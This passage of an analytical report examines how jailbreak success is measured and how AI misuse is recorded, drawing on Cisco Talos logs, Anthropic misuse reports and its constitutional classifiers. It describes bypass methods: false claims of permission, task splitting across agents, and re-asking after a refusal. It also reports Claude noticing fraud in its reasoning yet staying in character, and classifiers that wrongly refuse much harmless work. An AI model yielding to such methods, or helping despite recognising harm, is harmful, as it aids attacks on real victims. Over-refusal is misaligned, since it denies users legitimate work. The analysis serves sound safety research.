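| C | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| D | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| E | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

Under the original conditions, method B looked more than three times as effective as method A, but A did better than B with equal limits and the stricter rule. Method D's success rate fell only slightly when the researchers reduced the number of exchanges. It fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when three judges had to agree, because most of its apparent success came from a lenient judge.

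A rule that requires three judges to agree will miss some real successes, particularly because chat models used as judges can overlook many of them, as Gao found. The last column is therefore not the true success rate. The true rate for method B is presumably between 11.3% and 81.1%, a range too wide to be much help to a company deciding whether GPT-5 is safe enough.

A judge's false alarms also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers. If it checks ten answers per request and one flag counts as a successful attack, it will report success for about 9.6% of requests even when the model never fails (1 − 0.99^10, assuming independent errors). Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many answers, instead of only on single answers.

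If the judge in Cisco's test checked every answer in a conversation, false alarms could have accumulated and caused some of the rise from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader can't rule this out without knowing the judge's error rate.

### Newer tests that measure effort or include the product's safeguards

An alternative is to report how much effort a successful attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI tested four newer models, with their safeguards in place, using several hundred thousand prompts about cyberattacks and chemical, biological and similar weapons.

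For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every subject, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Developing an attack for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

A cost estimate has the advantage of including the number of tries, which can be easy to miss when results are given as a success rate. The estimates assume an attacker who puts in little effort and uses FAR.AI's own tools. Experts found many more jailbreaks for some models. The estimates also don't cover task splitting, which needs no universal jailbreak.

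Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces another measure that accounts for false refusals. This index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, giving more weight to the refusals.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through each company's own service and runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. This sensibly reflects what an attacker would face, but it also means that a difference between the two groups may come from the companies' filters rather than the models. For now the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out hard cases, such as an ordinary email that a fraudster could also send.

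### What a sound test should disclose

The problems with these tests suggest what a reader needs to know before relying on a success rate. This section looks at how much of that information Cisco's May 2026 report gives.

| What to disclose | Cisco's report |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Names the models and, for Grok, the reasoning mode |
| Safeguards in place | None added by Cisco, though some providers may apply their own |
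| Harmful requests used in each setting | Describes the categories, but the prompts differ between settings |
| Limits on turns, retries and restarts | Counts attacks and conversations, but gives no limits |
| Judge and its error rates | Neither |
| Margin of error | Yes, assuming independent attempts |
| Results of repeating single messages | None |
| False refusals | None |

Cisco does better than many others at reporting a margin of error. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

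Testers should also fix the number of attempts before they start, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend. Otherwise they can make an attack look more or less successful by choosing when to stop. It would be even better to report the success rate after one, five, ten and more attempts, so that a company can use the rate that fits the attackers it worries about. Testers should also record the exact model version, because nobody can repeat the test if the provider changes the model without changing its name.

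Conley and Chang want companies to publish a separate rate for each attack strategy, which would help developers find specific weaknesses. They also suggest a manual review whenever a model's single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule flags Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, but not Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold. A model that failed 60% of the time in both settings would not trigger a review either. A limit on each rate would make more sense than a limit on the difference.

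Cisco could fairly easily add the missing comparison with repeated messages. Sending each of the 2,006 single prompts to one model ten times would take 20,060 messages, about two thirds of the number Cisco sent in its single-turn test. If Cisco used the same harmful aims in the conversations and had the same judge score both sets of answers, the difference would show how much an attacker gains from holding a conversation instead of repeating the same prompt.

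## Records of real misuse from Cisco Talos and Anthropic

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, and Anthropic have both published records of real misuse. Talos read conversations that offenders had left on their own machines, while Anthropic investigated misuse of Claude from inside the service. In a test, the tester decides what to ask for and when to give up, whereas real offenders have their own aims and can use what they get from one answer somewhere else. Much of this evidence concerns coding assistants, in which a language model writes and runs programs on the user's computer, so it may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

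### Logs that offenders left behind

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log the user's requests on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on a collection of these logs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the offenders had exposed them online by mistake.

Reuters relied only on scam workers' memories, but Talos could read people's requests and the models' answers, and often found the finished tools as well. Talos's collection is patchy, however. One case includes 64 conversations and another only five, and for one French-speaking offender Talos recovered standing instructions and finished tools but no conversations.

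Offenders end up in the collection because they were careless, so careful ones are probably underrepresented. People who gave up after a model refused their first request are even harder to find, because they left no half-built tool or exposed server for a researcher to come across.

Talos gives no totals for requests or refusals, so its logs can show how safeguards fail but not how often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask an assistant for help with a crime. The safeguards lead 900 of them to give up permanently, and the other 100 get what they want. If one in ten of those 100 later exposes their logs, researchers find ten logs, all showing success. They would find the same if only 100 people had asked and the assistant had refused nobody, even though the safeguards stopped 90% of offenders in the first case and none in the second.

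### Permission that nobody checked

Talos found that, most of the time, offenders said they were allowed to do the work, for example because they owned the system or were taking part in a security competition, and the model went ahead. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Some offenders saved the claim in the assistant's long-term memory so that they wouldn't have to repeat it.

A false claim of permission is hard to detect because honest users make the same claim. Many companies pay outside researchers to attack their systems and report the flaws. One set of files seems to come from such a researcher, who listed which systems the client had opened for testing and which were off limits. The assistant helped produce more than 40 findings. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people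 who do this work for a living.

Novices who wanted help finding flaws in a company's systems often had to show written permission or a public invitation to test before the model would continue. But the same offender could get very different treatment from one conversation to the next. In the 64 conversations, which belonged to someone whose work looked partly legitimate, the assistant refused to attack a working website without written authorisation. In other conversations, it accepted a few words such as "my own server".

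In a worse failure, an operator with tens of millions of email addresses wanted to find out which ones still worked by sending each a message that looked like a routine privacy notice. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator then claimed that the recipients were former users, the model accepted this and made up an innocent explanation for why the address lists had other companies' names on them.

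Those names were good evidence against the operator's claim, and the model had just been discussing them. A safeguard can therefore fail even with access to the whole conversation, if it gives the user's latest statement more weight than everything before it. Talos also checked the claim against public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the service collected people's contacts without their consent.

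Offenders also divided risky work among several sessions and files. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus split each campaign among more than a dozen AI agents (models that use other software to carry out tasks) and gave no agent the whole aim. They broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected.

*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) gives task splitting the most prominence among the findings. But Talos didn't publish counts for the different methods, so it's unclear whether task splitting was more common than false claims of permission.

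### A refusal that came too late

One person in the logs, who seemed to know little about programming, wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic until it stops working. They told the model they were testing the defences of their home network. The model asked about the target and then built the tool. The user mentioned Android televisions only later, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model then objected, and continued to do so even though the user insisted that the devices were their own simulated computers.

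By then the user already had the basic tool. Reading the whole conversation would have helped only from the message that revealed the user's intent, whereas in the surprise-party example the guard could still block the answer that mattered. To withhold the tool, the model would have had to doubt the user's story about the home network. It had some reason to, since the user called the tests "attacks", which Talos considers unusual for someone doing honest testing.

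The late refusal still did some good because the tool had faults that the user couldn't fix alone, so each repair required another attempt to get the model to help. A better programmer could have made the repairs without the model.

In a test, a judge who read only the final answer would record this case as a refusal, while one who read every answer would record a successful attack. The second result is closer to what happened, but it leaves out the trouble the refusal caused afterwards.

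A refusal can also send an offender to another model. One Spanish speaker spent a long time trying to persuade one model to help find flaws in other people's apps, then switched to an uncensored model that cooperated. The safeguard would appear to have worked in the first provider's records.

### How much skill still matters

Talos concludes that an offender's skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices got tools that worked to some extent but couldn't improve them, while experts built very effective ones. The French-speaking offender, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, had a list of 9,180 systems to attack and collected data from 54. However, Talos judged people's skill and their results from the same material. Someone whose project goes badly will tend to look unskilled, so the link between skill and results may be weaker than it seems.

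In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The score combined the offender's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or possible damage. Skill had only a weak correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation.

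The two results can be partly reconciled. Talos described what offenders managed to build, while a risk score can be high because of damage that never happened. Guru and colleagues also left out accounts with too little detail to classify. If many of those belonged to beginners who soon gave up, the remaining accounts would be more alike in skill, which would weaken the correlation.

A case from June 2026 fits less well with the idea that skill limits what an offender can do. In *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports that a novice breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. The hacker also left obvious holes in the operation. Perhaps skill now limits the quality of an offender's work more than the number of victims.

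### Anthropic's espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful.

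The group's software divided each break-in into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and only the group's software kept track of how they fitted together. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Talos later found the same two methods among much less organised offenders.

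The requests got past the model's refusals, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the time between the first harmful request and the first ban is unknown. That would be one of the most useful figures for judging account enforcement. Bans may also have come too late for some victims, because the group appears to have handed over access to their systems to other teams.

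### What outside experts disputed

Many critics objected to what Anthropic's report left out. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes security specialists who complained that the report contained no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own networks, and gave them little else to verify. The criticism is fair, because the report was meant to help defenders. Anthropic's later reports publish such traces for many of their cases.

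Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta developed open-weight models itself, so both companies had a stake in the argument. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want evidence that others can check, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's account was false.

Experts also disagreed about Anthropic's estimate that AI had done 80–90% of the work. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa said she found the figure hard to believe. Claude had invented passwords and other findings, which people then had to correct. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science, also thought the account was overstated, but found the errors and task splitting plausible. Mike Wilkes, who teaches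 at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial and thought the novelty was that AI had coordinated them.

Claude's share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work in both. But this measure excludes the time people spent building the software. It also gives a minute of routine scanning the same weight as a minute spent deciding whether to go ahead with an attack, and people made those decisions.

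The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still faster than a person could work, but the mistake hurt the credibility of a report that outsiders already found hard to verify.

These disputes matter less for staged prompting, because both academics who doubted how independently Claude had worked accepted that the attackers had split up their tasks.

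### Account enforcement in practice

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude isn't available. It also counts accounts rather than people, and one person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts while producing fake news.

That case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of investigations published in September. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones and writes that they "aren't typical misuse".

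Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources as starting points for investigations. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in the September report through its own detection or investigations. It learned about a Kenyan operation from OpenAI, and about a Russian one in the Central African Republic from a research project called All Eyes on Wagner. Companies can evidently fill some of the gaps in each other's detection by sharing information.

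Some operations ran for more than two months before Anthropic stopped them. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. The sites were publishing coordinated articles by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only disruptions from December onwards, so the network ran for at least eleven weeks. Anthropic says it still disrupted the network early, before it had built a real audience. Another user spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Since the report starts in December, Anthropic removed that account at least two months after the vote.

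A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who thought they were talking to humans and paid to continue. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the fraud was almost impossible to see in any single conversation. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

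Anthropic has disclosed that an Iranian offender used accounts in 16 single-person organisations to develop surveillance tools. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the offender broke the job into smaller sessions. This is direct evidence from real misuse that splitting tasks weakens refusals, but Anthropic doesn't give a matching figure for the split requests, so the size of the effect is unknown.

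In another investigation, Claude refused to produce a report for Chinese security officials but complied when the user asked again. It then wrote guidance that named ten citizens for the authorities to control. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a phone-surveillance system for the state's intelligence service. The system runs on the agency's own computers with a different model, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant. Other banned users return, as the operator of a reseller platform in one of the report's biology cases did within days.

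Account history is much less useful when a hacker uses stolen access. Programmers connect their software to Claude with a key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' real owners. The history of such an account belongs partly to an innocent customer, who would also lose access if Anthropic disabled the key.

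### Comparing the two kinds of record

Talos and Anthropic each miss much of what the other can see.

| | Cisco Talos | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders included | Those who exposed their logs | Those whom Anthropic noticed |
| Models included | Several companies' models | Claude |
| What investigators can follow | One person's work, sometimes across several models | Requests from all the accounts they can link |
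| Main gap | People who gave up after a refusal | People whom nobody noticed |

The two companies see different evidence, which helps to explain why they sound so different. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection, partly because it was looking at projects that had got far enough to leave traces. Anthropic describes operations that it disrupted, since it can't describe the ones it missed. Each company's conclusion also suits its business. Biasini's advice to Axios was "Don't trust model guardrails", and Cisco sells protection that works outside the model. Anthropic benefits from showing that it catches people who misuse Claude.

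Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Offenders may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting dangerous ones. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many people tried to misuse a model, including those who gave up and those whom nobody caught. Comparing the two companies' records could at least help estimate how many were never caught. Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many of the next catch have marks.

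Suppose Talos had found 50 accounts misusing Claude, Anthropic had separately banned 200, and 10 were on both lists. These numbers are invented, but they would give an estimated total of

50 × 200 / 10 = 1,000

Anthropic would then have caught about one in five offenders. The method works only if being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. But someone careless enough to expose their logs is probably also easier for Anthropic to catch. That would put too many accounts on both lists, so the estimated total would be too low and Anthropic would seem to catch a larger share of offenders than it does.

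## Anthropic's classifiers that read the whole exchange

A company can measure how often its safeguards fail by red-teaming them, which means paying people to attack them and counting the attempts. Records of real misuse can't give this rate. Anthropic has red-teamed two generations of its "constitutional classifiers", which guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

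### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content a classifier should block or allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, gives the example that Claude may provide a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Training a classifier takes thousands of examples of each kind, and real ones are scarce, so the developers have a language model write requests for every item on the list and then answers to those requests. They use a model without refusal training because an ordinary one would refuse to write the harmful examples. Another model removes any remaining refusals. The developers then translate and reword the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text collected from contractors.

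Adding examples based on the permitted half of the list made the classifiers more than 40% better at catching attacks. The examples helped because Anthropic sets the blocking threshold to keep false refusals below a limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses real attacks.

When a new danger comes up, the developers can add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for anyone to attempt it.

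### Scoring an answer while Claude writes it

In the first generation, an input classifier read the user's text and a separate output classifier read Claude's answer. After every token, the output classifier used the text written so far to estimate how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Stopping is final, so a low score later on can't bring the answer back. To prepare the classifier for this, Sharma and colleagues gradually changed which score counted in training:

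score that counts = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

Anthropic raised ω, which controls how much the highest score so far counts, from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose the scores after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The third token counts as 0.2 at the start of training and as 0.7 at the end. Using the highest score from the start of training would make training unstable, because the classifier would learn only from the token with that score.

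The system can still stop an answer too late. On a set of 10,000 answers to attacks, it blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of all attempts a user would have seen something harmful before the answer stopped. During the paid trial, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered. One participant's attack looked like a complete success until Anthropic found the error.

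### The trials of the first generation

For the paid trial, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them took an active part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that would get Claude to answer all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

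None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. The participants tried both gradual escalation and task splitting, but the paper doesn't give success rates for each method.

Sharma and colleagues argue that the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through their length. This is only partly reassuring, because task splitting also works by getting useful details from harmless-sounding questions. It therefore matters a lot how useful the answers were, and Sharma and colleagues think many were much less useful than their scores suggest.

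The bigger problem was that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The team then built a cheaper version with new rules about chemical weapons and tested it on computer-generated attacks.

| Attacks on the first generation | Success without classifiers | Success with both classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the paid trial, against the prototype | 14% | 0.5% |
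| Computer-generated, against the later version | 86% | 4.4% |

The 14% in the first row is low because participants had changed many of their questions to get them past the classifiers. Even a model without refusal training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these requests. The input classifier alone cut the rate to 2%, and the output classifier then stopped three quarters of the remaining harmful answers.

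The later version needed 23.7% more computing than Claude alone and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is 19 more refusals, few enough that the increase could be due to chance.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version that guarded against questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one of eight questions, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

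Anthropic points out that breaking the demo was easier than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could have fixed them. These are fair points, but a real attacker would have more than a week.

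### Reading each answer with its conversation

Checking inputs and outputs separately could miss harmful exchanges, because a request and its answer can each look harmless until they are read together. Similarly, nobody can tell what "Yes, the second one" means without knowing the question.

Attacks that exploit this gap make Claude less accurate, since it has to work in an awkward way. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two worried them, because someone might find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

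The remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the user's text and then checks Claude's answer, a few tokens at a time, together with the conversation that led to it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier also did this job well, so they didn't need to train a new one.

They then ran more paid trials with eight forbidden questions. The table shows the number of serious breaks, meaning attacks that got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It also shows how much computing power each design used relative to the first.

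| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

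The exchange classifier had less than half as many breaks per attempt as the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 breaks about a quarter of the time. Attempts by the same person are also not independent, which further weakens the evidence. Anthropic also changed the reward system and half of the questions before the last two trials. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it receives information the separate classifiers lacked.

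Reading the whole exchange should help when a conversation moves gradually towards harm, since the classifier can take the earlier turns into account. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't publish a separate result for such attacks, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A task split across several conversations remains hard to catch if each answer is harmless within its own conversation, because the classifier doesn't read the user's other conversations.

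### A cheap check before the costly one

An exchange classifier takes a lot of computing because a fairly large model has to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced the computing needed by putting a classifier about a third of the size in front, which passed roughly 10% of traffic on to the larger one. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing but doesn't bother the user, so the small classifier can be set to flag exchanges more readily.

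In the final system, the first check is a linear probe. It is a simple formula applied to the numbers that Claude computes anyway as it writes, much like OpenAI's activation classifiers, and it costs almost nothing to run. When the probe's score is high enough, an exchange classifier reads the text as well, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

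A positive score suggests harmful text and a negative score suggests harmless text. In an invented example, the probe gives 2, the classifier gives −3 and the system blocks anything above 0. The final score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −3) = −0.25, so Claude continues and the user doesn't notice that the probe gave a positive score. If the classifier had given 1, the final score would have been 1.55 and the system would have stopped the answer.

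On recorded attacks, the probe and a classifier together did better than two classifiers. The probe and a classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, and layers help most when they miss different attacks.

Training the probe was harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If half of the answers with a certain opening later turn harmful, ordinary training teaches the probe to give that opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe's score z is highest:

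weight at position t = e^(z at t) / sum of e^z over all positions

With scores of −3, 0 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. In a harmful answer, the probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score, as long as it gives a high score later. A high score in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a large penalty. The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

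This makes the probe a useful complement to refusal training, which in the models studied by Qi and colleagues mostly affected the first few tokens of an answer. But the tests on recorded attacks cut off every exchange at 20,000 tokens. In a sample of Claude's traffic that Sharma and colleagues took for their cost estimates, the input alone averaged about 19,300 tokens. The tests therefore don't show how well the probe works in very long conversations.

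The final system needs 3.5% of the computing that the first design did. If the first design added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude, the final system adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

### One million harmless conversations

At the refusal rates in the two papers, the 2025 prototype would refuse about 440,000 of every million harmless single-question conversations with Claude. The later 2025 version would refuse 3,800 more than Claude alone, and the classifiers in the final 2026 system would refuse 500.

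In the 2026 system, the probe would send 55,000 of the conversations to the exchange classifier, and 54,500 of those would continue uninterrupted. If the system used only the probe, at the same threshold, it would refuse all 55,000.

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is the most favorable comparison available. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the first design, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

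The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The 0.38% is an increase over Claude's own refusals in a sample of conversations, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the classifiers flagged in a month. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower than 0.05%. But a conversation with ten questions has ten chances of a false refusal. If these were independent, the final system would interrupt about 5,000 of a million such conversations.

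Because attacks are rare, most refusals go to innocent people even if the classifiers very rarely block harmless conversations. Suppose they wrongly block 500 harmless conversations and stop 95 of 100 real attacks. Then 500 of the 595 refusals (84%) would be mistakes. A single block therefore doesn't prove that someone is an attacker, though repeated blocks on one account are better evidence.

The mistakes also fall mostly on people who ask about chemistry. In 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the later 2025 classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They also wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough to interpret the chemistry correctly.

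### Why the classifiers don't stop fraud

The classifiers in these papers can be criticized for covering a few grave dangers and leaving out crimes people are more likely to encounter. The published rules on chemical weapons list "creating a phishing scam" among the things the classifier should let through, because the developers wanted it to focus on chemical weapons and leave other harms to other safeguards.

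Sharma and colleagues defend the narrow focus with a simple model of a project that takes many steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that someone with an unguarded model completes each step with a probability of 95%. With the classifiers in place, the attacker gets full details for 60% of the steps and partial details for the rest, which lower the chance of completing a step to 50%. The average chance per step is then

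0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a project of 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls by a factor of about 36,000 (0.95^50 / 0.77^50). Sharma and colleagues, who use the median of simulated projects, put the factor at about 100,000. They present their figure only as an illustration, since a real person can ask again after a failed step.

Under the same model, the approach does little against fraud because a phishing email takes one step, and the chance of completing a single step falls only from 95% to 77%. A scammer who fails can also try again a minute later with little effort.

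Anthropic could write a constitution for fraud, which would probably catch requests that openly mention a scam. It wouldn't help when a fraudster asks for the same login notice a bank might want, because a classifier that reads the whole exchange can't distinguish the two if their exchanges are the same.

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic also had classifiers for cybersecurity. In a post on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists which uses the classifiers should and shouldn't block. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the permitted uses include fixing flaws and studying malicious software, but the classifiers may block a harmless request that isn't clearly safe.

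### Breaks after the trials

Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for their final system in 1,736 hours of attacks. This is encouraging, but participants in the 2025 demo spent about twice as long in total, and none of them got through all eight questions until the sixth day. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe during its paid trial either. Experts outside the trial later found some, according to a footnote in the paper, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. A trial like this measures how hard a system is to break for the people who took part, and more skilled people may do better.

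The launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 led to a dispute about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic answered that this wasn't a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Both sides could be right about what the model wrote and still disagree, because they define a jailbreak differently, and outsiders can't settle the matter from a few screenshots.

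*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another claimed jailbreak technique prompted the US government to put export controls on the models. They returned at the start of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result for a repair, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported yet. In its own account, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests.

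Fable 5 was already stricter than the earlier figures would suggest. At its launch, Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and a weaker model would then answer. Five percent of a million sessions is 50,000, compared with 500 in the example above, although a weaker answer is less annoying than a refusal and the new safeguards cover more subjects. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, after biologists complained about blocked work, Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85%.

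Anthropic has also begun to grade jailbreaks by severity instead of only counting them. Its draft scale for cybersecurity has five levels, based partly on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do and how wide a range of tasks it helps with. Severity grades are more informative than a single success rate. In its September system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic reported that testers had found no jailbreak of critical severity.

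The classifiers have become more important with the newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing the system card, notes that Mythos's more permissive safeguards are the only difference. Anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards would therefore have abilities that Anthropic otherwise reserves for organisations it has vetted.

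### Outside tests and other companies' products

The UK's AI Security Institute and two companies, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, tested prototypes of the first generation of these classifiers by attacking them. The institute also tested versions of the second generation, as did its American counterpart, CAISI, and the nonprofit FAR.AI. The two papers name these groups as testers only in their acknowledgements, and don't report how long each group worked, which version it attacked or what it found. Cunningham and colleagues don't name the experts in the footnote, who may have come from one of these groups.

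In the best published outside result, FAR.AI estimated in July 2026 that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI tested the whole product, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from the classifiers and how much from Claude's own refusals. An attacker planning something on the scale of a chemical weapon might also be willing to pay that much.

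Other companies can copy the method but can't assume they will get the same results. A probe works only on the model it was trained for, and only someone with access to that model's internal calculations can build one. Companies' first checks also differ. OpenAI's fast classifier looks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's first check looks for signs of a harmful exchange. A topic check might miss a disguised request that doesn't seem to be about biology, but it doesn't need to recognise an attack.

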